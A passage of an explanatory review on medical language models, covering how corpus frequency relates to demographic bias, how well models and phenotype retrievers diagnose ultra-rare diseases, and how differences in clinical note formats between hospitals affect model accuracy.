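Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, also found no benefit when they compared Llama 3.1 with a medically fine-tuned version. The general model chose the right definition 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be chance. When asked whether a term was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 368 cases that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it had labelled as jargon, and it was also overconfident.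 Largely the same components carried the relevant information in both models, and giving some of them less weight closed the gap. The medical model's problem therefore looks more like an overestimate of how common jargon is than a lack of knowledge about it.

Relative frequency also seemed to matter for false medical claims. Jia and colleagues examined 12 disputed claims and found that a model's tendency to repeat one tracked the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number. Dolma had an estimated 46,000 documents supporting a link between vaccines and autism, but these were only 31% of the documents that took a side. About 330 documents supported magnet therapy as a treatment for arthritis, which was 66% of those that took a side, and none of the three models with open training corpora denied that claim. Twelve claims are too few to establish that models learn proportions,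 but the pattern is consistent with it.

### Do models copy the corpus?

Keeling (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine* that a common explanation of bias in medical AI, that models copy their data, suits models trained for one clinical task better than general language models that developers later adapt to medicine. As an example of this explanation, Keeling quotes a 2021 report in which the US Food and Drug Administration called machine-learning systems "prone to mirroring biases present in the data".

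Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, tested the explanation on 89 diseases. They searched The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and counted how often each disease appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", filled in every combination, and averaged the scores a model gave the resulting sentences. For each disease, they ranked the groups once by the corpus counts and once by the model's scores. For 15 diseases, official health survey data provided a third ranking, by real prevalence.

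The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five groups form ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on seven and disagree on three, tau is 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average about 0.

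Pythia and Mamba were the most informative models in the study because they were trained only on The Pile. The tau between their rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. Their rankings agreed better with the corpus, especially on gender, but that agreement was still often poor. In the corpus, Indigenous people ranked second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, whereas the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all of them. Larger models followed the corpus's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones, and agreement was no better for diseases that the corpus mentioned more often. The paper's introduction describes the models' scores as aligned with the corpus, but its results section calls the agreement on the top racial group "generally poor".

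These results are evidence against the idea that a model simply reproduces word counts. Pythia and Mamba had no other training text that could explain the mismatch. They may have learned one general ordering of the groups and applied it to most diseases, or picked up cues that a count of nearby words misses. The counts were also crude, since they included "white" in "white blood cells" as a mention of race.

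The comparison with real prevalence is also weak because the survey data rank groups by how likely their members are to have a disease, while the example template asks which group most patients belong to. White people are the majority in the United States, so they can make up most of a disease's patients even if another group has a higher rate. A model could answer this template correctly and score badly on race. This matters much less for gender, because there are about as many men as women, but tau was near zero there too. With only two groups, tau is either 1 or −1 for each disease, so an average near zero means the model ranked them correctly for about half the diseases, as it would by guessing.

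*Cross-Care* measures which groups a model associates with a disease, not how common the disease is according to the model's output, so it also doesn't test the base rate in the Wilson disease example.

Chen and colleagues then tested widely used open models, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. Across models, languages and training methods, tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. Alignment, further training to make a model follow instructions and human preferences, did not correct the rankings. Two alignment methods left Llama 2's racial rankings almost unchanged. A third, which uses human feedback, changed them but did not make them more accurate. Further pretraining on medical text had the same result. The answers also depended on language. Llama and Mistral models favoured women in Chinese and men in French,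 although the templates were about the same American population.

### Race and gender in other corpora

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, counted mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Only 8% of the mentions had a racial term within the surrounding 100 words. Of those racial terms, 45.7% referred to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population, and 37.7% to white people, who make up about 58%. One likely reason for this mismatch is that writers often leave race out when a patient is white. Some of the matches for "Black" may also refer to the colour rather than to race.

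In The Pile, by contrast, white was the most frequent racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The two studies used different corpora, word lists and windows of text, and their results show how much a claim about corpus frequency can depend on the counting method.

Hansen and colleagues compared their counts from RedPajama with patient cases that GPT-4 had written in an earlier study. Black patients with hypertension were somewhat over-represented in RedPajama and far more so in GPT-4's cases. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in RedPajama relative to real prevalence, but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. The researchers call their evidence mixed. They suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or reach it indirectly, for example by linking race to poverty and poverty to illness. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data,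 so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it.

In an earlier experiment, *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) took SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on hospital notes from MIMIC-III. Before and after this training, they gave it sentences such as "this is a 82 yo [GEND] with a discharge diagnosis of htn" and compared the probabilities of male and female words to fill the blank, adjusting for how likely each word was without the diagnosis. The gender difference was significant in two of eight categories before the extra training and in seven afterwards, and all seven favoured men.

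Hypertension affects men and women about equally, but 55.8% of the MIMIC-III patients whose notes mentioned it were men, and the model learned to favour men. This supports the copying explanation. Mental illness fits it less well, because 51.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it were women, yet the model still favoured men. It may have learned that patients in this corpus are usually men and applied that pattern even to conditions where most were women.

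Zhang and colleagues also used the model's representation of each note to predict diagnoses and deaths in 57 tasks. In 13 of them, the share of true cases found differed significantly between men and women, and eight of the 13 favoured men. They tried to remove information about gender during pretraining, but nine significant gaps remained. They caution that some gaps may have medical causes, such as women having more complicated combinations of illnesses.

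In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) argues that most of the biases in ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model trained on MIMIC-III, arise in the model rather than come from the notes. In 21 of 32 significant differences between racial and gender groups, the model's predictions ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

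This is weak evidence. If the directions were random, 21 or more of the 32 would disagree about 6% of the time. The word frequencies also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, which is the rate for a word that appears once in a sample of about 2,400 tokens.

### Tests on newer models

More recent studies have tested models directly on population figures. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) used ten US datasets, several of them health surveys, to check models' answers to questions such as how likely a person with given characteristics is to have diabetes. Scores ran from 0, no better than an uninformed guess, to 100, statistically indistinguishable from the dataset. The best open models scored 41 when a question specified one characteristic and 33 when it specified two to five.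 On a subset of the harder questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models but worse than a rule that gave everyone the national average, which scored 46. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on any of the 11 tasks where it had scored zero. Most of the health questions concerned common conditions, for which public statistics are easy to find, so these models' base rates for rare diseases are unlikely to be better.

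Models are also poor at simulating a realistic group of patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated mental-health responses from four low-cost models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, with a US health survey and found that the simulated people did not match any real population.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, had five models write 100 cases of each of ten diseases, with instructions to follow the real racial distribution. None of the five (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Llama 3.3) matched it for any disease. They may still have learned the correct percentages. The models wrote each case separately, so one that always assigned the most likely race would produce a badly skewed set either way. The five models' results for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were almost identical, as they would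 be if each had given nearly every patient the same race.

The same models varied less by race when diagnosing a patient. Xing and Gouliev gave them ten real emergency cases, changed only the patient's race, and checked where the three most important diagnoses appeared in each model's list. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 showed no significant differences, while Gemini had two, Llama four and Grok eight. A detailed case gives a model more evidence than a disease name alone, so a wrong assumption about who gets the disease should matter less. But the study ran each version of a case only ten times per model, too few to rule out small differences.

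## How well do language models diagnose rare diseases, and is missing data the reason?

If a shortage of text weakens a model, the effect should be largest for ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people. *One Score, Two Decisions* (August 2026), a paper mostly by University of Glasgow researchers, tested 16 language model configurations and two conventional diagnostic programs on the same patients, and scored ultra-rare and less rare diseases separately.

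### Diagnosis from a list of findings

The patients came from Phenopacket Store, a collection of 10,374 published cases. Each record contains a confirmed diagnosis and a list of phenotype terms, standard labels for a patient's observable findings. Dana Marsh's record might list tremor, slurred speech and Kayser–Fleischer rings. The models received only these terms, not the case report, and had to list five diagnoses from most to least likely.

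The researchers drew 2,000 cases at random and grouped them by how common each disease is according to Orphanet, a reference database on rare diseases. One group contained 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. A second group was for less rare diseases and would include Wilson disease, which affects about 1 in 30,000 people. The researchers separately analysed a third group, for diseases with no listed prevalence. This group was large because Orphanet gives a prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases in the collection.

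The table shows Recall@1, the share of cases in which the first-ranked answer was correct.

| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models (7–32 billion parameters) | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models (8–70 billion) | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
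| Phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 21.2% | 13.3% |

Seven of the eight small models correctly diagnosed about a third or more of the less rare cases, but none reached 5% on the ultra-rare ones. Medical training made little difference. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 3.6% on ultra-rare diseases, while Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with the same base, scored 4.6%. Size mattered more. The 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM scored 6.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored far higher.

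Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 1.9 points on the patients it answered both with and without reasoning. The overall difference was 3.8 points, but about half of that came from missing answers. With reasoning on, the model returned a usable list for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the other 90 were harder cases.

The phenotype retriever, which got the highest ultra-rare score, is not a language model. It compares the patient's findings with a curated profile of each of 8,553 diseases, adds up the weights of the findings they share, and ranks the diseases by their totals. A finding's weight is the negative logarithm of the fraction of diseases that have it. Tremor would have a weight of 2.4 if it appeared in 800 profiles, and Kayser–Fleischer rings would have a weight of 8.4 if they appeared in two. A disease with ten known patients has a profile just as a common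 disease does, though perhaps a shorter one.

Clinicians already use Exomiser, normally with the patient's genome as well. It ranks genes instead of diseases, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes another such tool, LIRICAL, which estimates how much each finding raises or lowers the odds of each disease. This is the same calculation as in the neurologist's choice between Wilson disease and essential tremor.

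A finer breakdown by prevalence shows that scores fell much more steeply with rarity for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, than for the retriever. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 45.8% on diseases affecting 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% on those affecting 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% on anything rarer. The retriever scored 34.0%, 26.7% and 25.2% on the same three classes.

### A limit that confidence can't lift

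A hospital might tolerate a low Recall@1 if the system endorsed its first answer only when confident and left the other cases to a specialist. Whether this can work depends on how many of the first answers are correct.

Suppose a model's first answer is right for a share *p* of *N* patients, and the system endorses its answer for a share *c* of them. The endorsed answers can't include more than *pN* correct ones, because no others exist, or more than *cN*, because that is how many answers it endorses. Dividing by *cN* gives the highest possible accuracy among endorsed answers:

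accuracy ≤ min(1, *p*/*c*)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the small models on ultra-rare disease, *p* is 4.6%, so it gets 46 of every 1,000 such patients right. If the system endorses its answers for 100 of them (*c* = 10%), even a perfect confidence score could only include those 46, so at most 46% of the endorsed answers can be right (0.046/0.10). Better calibration can't raise this ceiling, because it only changes which answers the system endorses. To be right half the time at this coverage, a model needs a *p* of at least 5%. With Llama's actual confidence scores, about 13% of its most confident tenth of answers were correct, far below the ceiling, even when the researchers broke ties in its favour.

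The ceiling is higher if the doctor reads all five suggestions. Llama listed the right disease among its five for 8.4% of ultra-rare patients, which raises its ceiling to 84%. A 50% target is then impossible for four of the eight small models instead of all eight. The DeepSeek models have a *p* above 10%, so their ceiling at this coverage is 100%, but that alone doesn't make their confidence scores useful. All three configurations passed 50% when the researchers broke ties in their favor, but only one did when ties were broken at random.

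The gap between the retriever's first and second scores is a better signal. A patient with many recorded findings shares some of them with many diseases, so a high top score may mean only that the record is long. Subtracting the second score removes much of that effect. Among the tenth of ultra-rare cases with the largest gaps, the retriever was right 81% of the time, compared with 46% for the tenth with the highest top scores. But the method is biased towards thorough records. The system endorsed no answers for the 217 patients in the sample with only one or two recorded findings, although the retriever was nearly as accurate on them as on patients with eight to eleven.

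### How far to trust the scores

The retriever's lead over the language models is the least certain result. For 60.6% of the ultra-rare cases, the publication that described the patient was also a source for the disease's profile, so the retriever was partly matching patients against their own published descriptions. One curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records and also contributed about 21,800 entries to the profiles.

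Without any correction, the retriever scored 49.4% on ultra-rare disease. The 25.6% in the table is its score after the researchers removed profile entries that only the patient's own publication supported. When they removed every entry that publication supported, even if other papers did too, the score fell to 5.2%. At 5.2%, it would be far behind DeepSeek and clearly ahead of only five of the eight small models. The stricter correction also removes real knowledge, so the retriever's true score probably lies between 5.2% and 25.6%.

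To narrow the range, the researchers ran the retriever on 243 ultra-rare cases from three collections curated by other groups. It scored 23.0% overall, close to the higher figure, but 0% on one collection of 27 cases and 53.8% on another of 39, so a hospital couldn't predict its own results from the average. The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the published case reports could be in their training data and the researchers didn't correct for this.

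Curators also recorded the findings after the diagnosis was known. By then Dana's list would include the rings in her eyes, but her family doctor had little more than a tremor to go on. *RareLens* (2026), which presents a system for the whole course of rare-disease care, makes the related criticism that existing systems typically depend on the results of later investigations.

The Glasgow team simulated thinner records by deleting the most distinctive findings first:

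| Ultra-rare Recall@1 | Full record | 30% deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype retriever | 25.6% | 16.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 18.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

With 30% of the findings removed, the retriever kept about two thirds of its accuracy and DeepSeek kept less than a third. The test was deliberately harsh, because real records also lack uninformative findings. Still, the scores in the main table are probably too high for patients at an early stage of their illness.

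Other features of the benchmark may make the language models look worse than they are. A program matched each disease name a model wrote to a catalogue entry. When tested on unfamiliar synonyms, it found the right entry for only 39.6% of ultra-rare diseases, compared with 49.9% of less rare ones. But even if every failed match had hidden a correct answer, the best small model's score would rise only from 4.6% to 11.6%. The format of the input could matter more. A bare list of terms leaves out the order in which symptoms appeared, how severe they were and which relatives had them, and language models are good at reading such detail. The study also tested no frontier models except DeepSeek's, so other current models may score higher than 22.4%.

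*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ranking in 5,213 published cases. Exomiser put the right diagnosis first in 35.5% of them, compared with 13.3% to 21.2% in the Glasgow study. Both teams ran it without genetic data. The difference probably comes from the mix of cases and the stricter scoring in Glasgow, where Exomiser had to pick out the causative gene from about 20,000. Like the Glasgow team, Reese and colleagues generated their prompts from phenotype terms, so their study has the same problem of bare input and isn't fully independent confirmation.

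### Rare among patients or rare in text?

These scores don't show that missing text causes the failures, because the benchmark sorts diseases by prevalence (the share of people who have them) rather than by corpus frequency (how often they appear in the text the model learned from). Rarer diseases usually appear less often in that text, but some very rare diseases are famous, and little is written about some more common ones.

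The Glasgow researchers tried to separate them, but first had to account for a few diseases that dominate the less rare group. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for 405 of that group's 1,167 patients in the full collection, and the top five diseases account for 59.6%. When the researchers averaged over diseases instead of patients, the small models' score on the less rare group fell from about 40% to about 10%. Their scores on ultra-rare diseases had been roughly 9 to 25 times lower than on less rare ones, but with this averaging they were only 2 to 6 times lower. Much of the models' apparent skill on less rare diseases therefore came from a handful of well-known ones, as the missing-data explanation would predict.

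The researchers couldn't measure how much text about each disease was in the models' training data, so they used the number of patients with the disease in Phenopacket Store as a stand-in. They then compared less rare and ultra-rare diseases with the same number of patients there. If patient numbers reflected the amount of training text, and that amount explained the gap between the two groups, the gap should have shrunk towards zero.

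| Comparison | Gap in Recall@1 between less rare and ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|
| All diseases | 0.159 |
| Diseases grouped by number of patients | 0.151 |
| 13 matched pairs of diseases | 0.169 |

The gap hardly changed, but there are good reasons not to conclude from this that something other than frequency makes ultra-rare diseases hard to diagnose.

The main problem is that the stand-in for coverage, the number of patients per disease in the collection, barely differs between the two groups. The 81 less rare diseases have 1,167 patients, an average of 14.4 each, and the 291 ultra-rare diseases have 4,780, an average of 16.4. Leaving out neurofibromatosis type 1 lowers the less rare average to 9.5. By this measure, ultra-rare diseases have slightly more coverage, as expected in a collection curated to document rare diseases, whereas in books, journals and web pages they almost certainly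 have less. Adjusting for a variable can explain a gap between two groups only if the groups differ on it, so there was little reason to expect the gap to shrink, whatever its cause.

The matched comparison also had only thirteen pairs. It could reliably detect a difference of 0.118 or more, so it could show that a gap remained but not whether the gap had shrunk moderately. The gap of 0.159 is larger than the paper's averages for the eight small models imply (about 10% against 1.3% to 4.9%), so it seems to come from a different set of models or diseases. The researchers say that these tests limit the frequency explanation but do not isolate an effect of prevalence.

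They rely more on the retriever's results, arguing that because it does well with the same findings, the evidence is in the input and the models fail to use it. The retriever's success shows that the findings are informative to a system that has a profile of every disease, but not that the language models ever learned such profiles. A doctor who had never read about Wilson disease would also fail to use the copper result, because they would lack the knowledge to interpret it.

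The retriever's results help rule out another explanation, that ultra-rare diseases are simply harder to tell apart. If they were, the retriever should also lose much of its accuracy on them. Its accuracy fell only from 31.4% to 25.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and from 6.1% to 5.2% under the strictest correction for shared sources. Averaged over diseases, it did better on the ultra-rare group. Only the language models' accuracy dropped steeply, so their training is a more likely cause than the diseases themselves.

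RareArena (2026), a benchmark built from case reports in the open archive PubMed Central, supports the frequency explanation more directly. It found no decline in accuracy with prevalence and linked differences in accuracy between diseases to how often PubMed mentions them. The Glasgow paper argues that prevalence in RareArena has little connection with the amount of text, because every disease in the benchmark has already appeared in the literature that models train on. This is a fair reason not to conclude that prevalence is irrelevant, but it does not undermine the link with PubMed mentions, which are a better measure of public text than a curator's case count. Mentions could also reflect other things, such as how thoroughly doctors have described a disease and how distinctive it is.

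The amount of training text about a disease also depends on the language. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested 4,917 case descriptions covering 360 genetic diseases in ten languages. Performance was similar across the languages, even though training text is mostly English. A model can evidently learn about a disease from English text and recognise it in a case described in another language, but this doesn't help when there is little text about the disease in any language.

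*MIMIC-RD* (2026) identified 223 real hospital patients with mentions of rare diseases and found that open models did poorly at diagnosing them. Most patients had at least one finding that matched Orphanet's description of their disease, so the paper attributes most failures to poor ranking instead of missing findings. But one match doesn't show that a record has enough information for a diagnosis, because a finding such as "tremor" matches Wilson disease and many other conditions. The study also found that correctly diagnosed patients had far more matching findings, which suggests that thin records do cause some of the errors.

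Too little text is probably a large part of why the models fail, and small models seem to retain less of the text there is. A firmer test would use models with open training corpora, as Jia and colleagues did for hospital jargon, and count the documents about each disease. It would also check what a model knows about a disease before asking for a diagnosis. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, on the core features of rare diseases and the genes that cause them. Asking the same models to diagnose patients with those diseases would show how many errors come from facts they never learned.

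Even if missing text is the main cause, hospital notes may not be the right text to add, because a large hospital corpus will often include no patients with a given extremely rare disease. Most of what is known about such a disease is in a few papers and reference databases.

### Looking the disease up

A system can consult those papers and databases when it diagnoses a patient, instead of relying on what the model learned in training. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRare, in which several language-model agents work together, using more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. DeepRare accepts both free-text descriptions and structured data.

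LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that DeepRare's first answer was correct in 64.4% of 163 difficult cases, compared with 54.6% for five doctors who each had more than ten years' experience and received the same data. The difference is about 16 cases. Ten rare-disease specialists reviewed the system's reasoning and agreed with it 95.4% of the time. *One Score, Two Decisions* criticises the evaluation of DeepRare and similar systems for not separating diseases by prevalence or removing overlap between the cases and the sources the systems consult. A system that can search the literature might find a published report of the same patient. The 64.4% therefore can't be compared with the 22.4% or 25.6% in the Glasgow table.

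Retrieval also fails if the search doesn't return the right disease. The Glasgow paper cites a finding by Elmofty and Leser (2026) that whether retrieval beats a language model's direct answer depends on whether the search returns that disease. The disease databases are also incomplete. In one of the outside collections, three of the 27 patients had diseases with no recorded findings in the retriever's knowledge base, so it could not have identified those diseases.

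Language models and retrievers make different mistakes. Always picking the better of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer and the retriever's would raise accuracy on ultra-rare disease from 25.4% to 39.2%. The Glasgow researchers trained a classifier to make that choice, using signals such as the model's confidence and the retriever's score gap, but gained only 0.2 points. Their classifier chose between two finished answers, whereas DeepRare's agents can draw on outside sources while working out the diagnosis, which may make better use of both the language model and the retriever.

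### Are hard cases the same as rare ones?

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, produced the most striking recent result. Microsoft announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) alongside a paper in *Science* in October. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask about the patient's history and which examination findings matter, then orders tests and follows up with more if the results call for them, revising its hypotheses throughout.

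MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. On cases from an American emergency department, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Park also cites a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals would send such cases to specialists or a team.

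These results are strong evidence that AI systems can solve hard diagnostic problems, but weaker evidence that they can diagnose ultra-rare diseases. A case can be hard because a fairly common disease appears in an unusual form, because two illnesses overlap, or because an early test was misleading. In such cases, the models' training data may include thousands of pages about the disease. The published scores don't separate diseases by prevalence, and 304 cases could cover only a small fraction of the thousands of rare diseases.

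MAI-DxO also had a much better chance of finding the answer because it could request information, whereas the models in Glasgow got a fixed list of terms. Given Dana's tremor, such a system could ask about her liver and order a ceruloplasmin test, if it considered Wilson disease. The journal's cases suit this approach because doctors had already investigated each patient thoroughly. King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) explains that the journal publishes such case records every week, so models may have seen some of the older ones in training. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the evaluation was a simulation and didn't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that MIMIC's records come from.

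Results from patients whom doctors had failed to diagnose are closer to the problem of ultra-rare disease. In June 2026, ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* reported on a study of such patients. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026) put the number of children diagnosed with the model's help at 18, and Levy (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat, identified the model as OpenAI's o3. In those 18 cases, a general model found something that specialists had missed for years. The count of solved cases doesn't give the model's Recall@1, though, because it leaves out the patients for whom the model's suggestions were wrong.

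## How do records differ between hospitals, and what does a model lose when it moves?

A model that accurately recognizes a disease in notes like those it was trained on may still miss it at a hospital whose notes look different. Researchers check for this through external validation, testing the model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. The loss of accuracy in these tests ranges from none to substantial. Its cause is often hard to identify, because both the patients and the wording of the notes differ between hospitals.

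### One admission at two hospitals

Suppose Dana Marsh could have been admitted for Wilson disease at either of two invented hospitals. At Northside, doctors type freely and put their conclusion first:

Hospitals can differ in how they order and abbreviate their notes, so a model trained at one hospital might misread notes from another. Suppose a note opens with the assessment and plan: "24F, tremor + dysarthria. KF rings. Cerulo 8 mg/dL, urine Cu 240 mcg/24h. WD, start penicillamine." The history comes next. The patient has had a tremor in her right hand for eight months, her speech slurs when she is tired, and she denies drinking alcohol. The physical exam comes last and reads "WD/WN. No jaundice, no ascites." "WD" means Wilson disease in the plan and "well developed" in the exam. A model trained on notes that put the assessment last, or that used "WD" only for "well developed", might miss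 the diagnosis.

At Southside, doctors fill in a form:

> Presenting complaint: Tremor of right hand, 8 months. Slurred speech.
>
> Does the patient drink alcohol? No
>
> Jaundice: No. Ascites: No. Seizures: No.
>
> Eyes: Brown ring at edge of both corneas.
>
> Caeruloplasmin: 0.08 g/L. Urinary copper: 3.8 µmol/24 h.
>
> Plan: Penicillamine. See problem list.

The problem list is on another screen and contains the entry "Hepatolenticular degeneration", the old name for Wilson disease.

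The two notes agree on every fact they share, but a model trained on Northside's notes could make mistakes on Southside's. Developers often cut notes to a fixed length, so it matters that Northside's first line gives the whole case while Southside's mentions only a tremor and slurred speech. Software that looks for the history under the heading "HPI" would find nothing in the Southside note.

Records also differ in the names they use. A model has to link "KF ring" to a brown ring at the edge of the cornea, and general models don't always recognise such shorthand. Even a condition as common as anaemia is listed under different names in different record systems, according to *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), a review of diagnostic errors. Southside's note never names Dana's disease, so in a corpus built only from notes, she would be a patient taking penicillamine for no stated reason.

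A model that ignores units can raise false alarms and miss signs of disease. Suppose it has learned at Northside that a ceruloplasmin below 20 mg/dL is low. A healthy person's result at Southside might be 0.30 g/L, which equals 30 mg/dL, but the model would treat it as extremely low and flag possible Wilson disease. Urinary copper above 100 micrograms a day also points to Wilson disease, but the model would treat Dana's 3.8 micromoles as normal, even though it equals Northside's 240 micrograms.

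Southside's form also prints "jaundice", "ascites" and "seizures" in every note, whether or not the patient has them, so a program that counts keywords would record all three for every patient. Many programs handle negation by looking for a word such as "no" or "denies" in the same sentence as the term. This works for "Denies EtOH" but fails for "Does the patient drink alcohol? No", because "No" is in a separate sentence.

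### A hospital's style as a sign of disease

A model can also learn to use a hospital's writing style as evidence of a diagnosis. Suppose developers pool 1,000 neurology notes from each hospital. Northside is a referral centre for Wilson disease, so 100 of its notes describe patients with the disease, compared with five at Southside. A note with the heading "HPI" then has a 10% chance of describing a Wilson patient, and a note with "Presenting complaint" has a 0.5% chance. Using the heading to predict the disease therefore lowers the training loss.

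A model that read only the heading would do fairly well at identifying Wilson disease. Given one random patient with the disease and one without, it would score the first higher about 74% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing on held-back notes from the same two hospitals wouldn't expose the problem, because the heading is just as informative in those notes. The model would fail at a third hospital that writes "HPI" but hardly ever sees Wilson disease.

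Reports differ between real hospitals in ways that could cause this kind of error. In *Assessment of the impact of EHR heterogeneity for clinical research*, Fu, Leung and colleagues (2020) compared brain-scan reports from the Mayo Clinic and Tufts Medical Center in Boston, looking for silent brain infarcts, which are areas of tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel in people who never had stroke symptoms. Tufts radiologists wrote long, standardised reports, while those at Mayo wrote short, definitive ones. Suppose the Tufts reports often included a stock phrase such as "no acute territorial infarction" and the Mayo reports never did.

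Such a phrase would rule out a large, recent stroke but reveal little about whether the patient had an old, silent infarct. Among patients over 50, the researchers found silent infarcts in 7.4% at Tufts and 12.5% at Mayo. A model trained on both sets of reports could therefore lower its estimate of the chance of a silent infarct when a report contained the phrase, simply because the phrase would indicate that the report came from Tufts.

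### How much do real notes vary?

Fu, Vassilaki and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions*, measured how three institutions record whether older patients can manage daily activities such as dressing and bathing. They sampled 673 participants in a long-running study of ageing and marked every relevant statement in the participants' medical notes.

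| Institution | Patients | Documents per patient | Statements per patient | Statements per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic medical centre | 200 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Network of community health systems | 203 | 20.6 | 17.8 | 0.87 |
| Community hospital | 270 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.42 |

The network's records contained almost twelve times as many statements per patient as the community hospital's, mostly because each patient had more documents, but also because each document contained twice as many statements. A model trained on the network's notes could learn to expect several mentions of a problem and then treat a single mention at the community hospital as weak evidence.

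The researchers identified four main types of templated statement at the first two institutions and almost none at the community hospital. One type was a full sentence listing the tasks a patient could do alone. Another was a list of questions and answers, much like Southside's form. A standard negation tool failed on these because it processed one sentence at a time. A third type came from physical therapists and included entries such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance". This entry describes what the therapist hopes the patient will achieve within a week, but a model could easily mistake it for what the patient can do now.

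The information was often consistent, and the main difficulty for software was the format. When a document at the academic centre recorded the same ability in two formats, such as "Do you have difficulty dressing? No" and "Dressing: Independent", the two agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.963. Some facts were also missing from the notes because nurses at that centre entered their assessments in a separate table called a flowsheet.

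*Contextual Variation of Clinical Notes induced by EHR Migration* (Miller, Moon and colleagues, 2023) compared notes by doctors in four specialties at two Mayo Clinic sites, before and after each site changed its record system. Wording and meaning varied significantly between record systems and between specialties, but only slightly between the two sites. Location may matter more for unrelated hospitals, which probably share fewer habits than two in the same organisation. Even within one hospital, a change of record system can make a model trained on the older notes out of date.

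*Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (2026) describes a major change of record system at one institution. The new fields for when patients should return for their next colonoscopy were filled in inconsistently, while the real recommendations stayed in older free-text notes. The paper cites two earlier studies in which software could extract the recommended intervals, but only from tightly templated reports.

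The type of text can also change which model works best. In *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Mikkelsen (2026) tested software that searches medical documents. An embedding model converts each document and query into a list of numbers, and the search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Mikkelsen ran 12 configurations on three collections of 500 documents: dictated notes, published case reports and notes written by a language model. With two types of query (keywords and sentences) and four ways of splitting the documents, this made 288 combinations.

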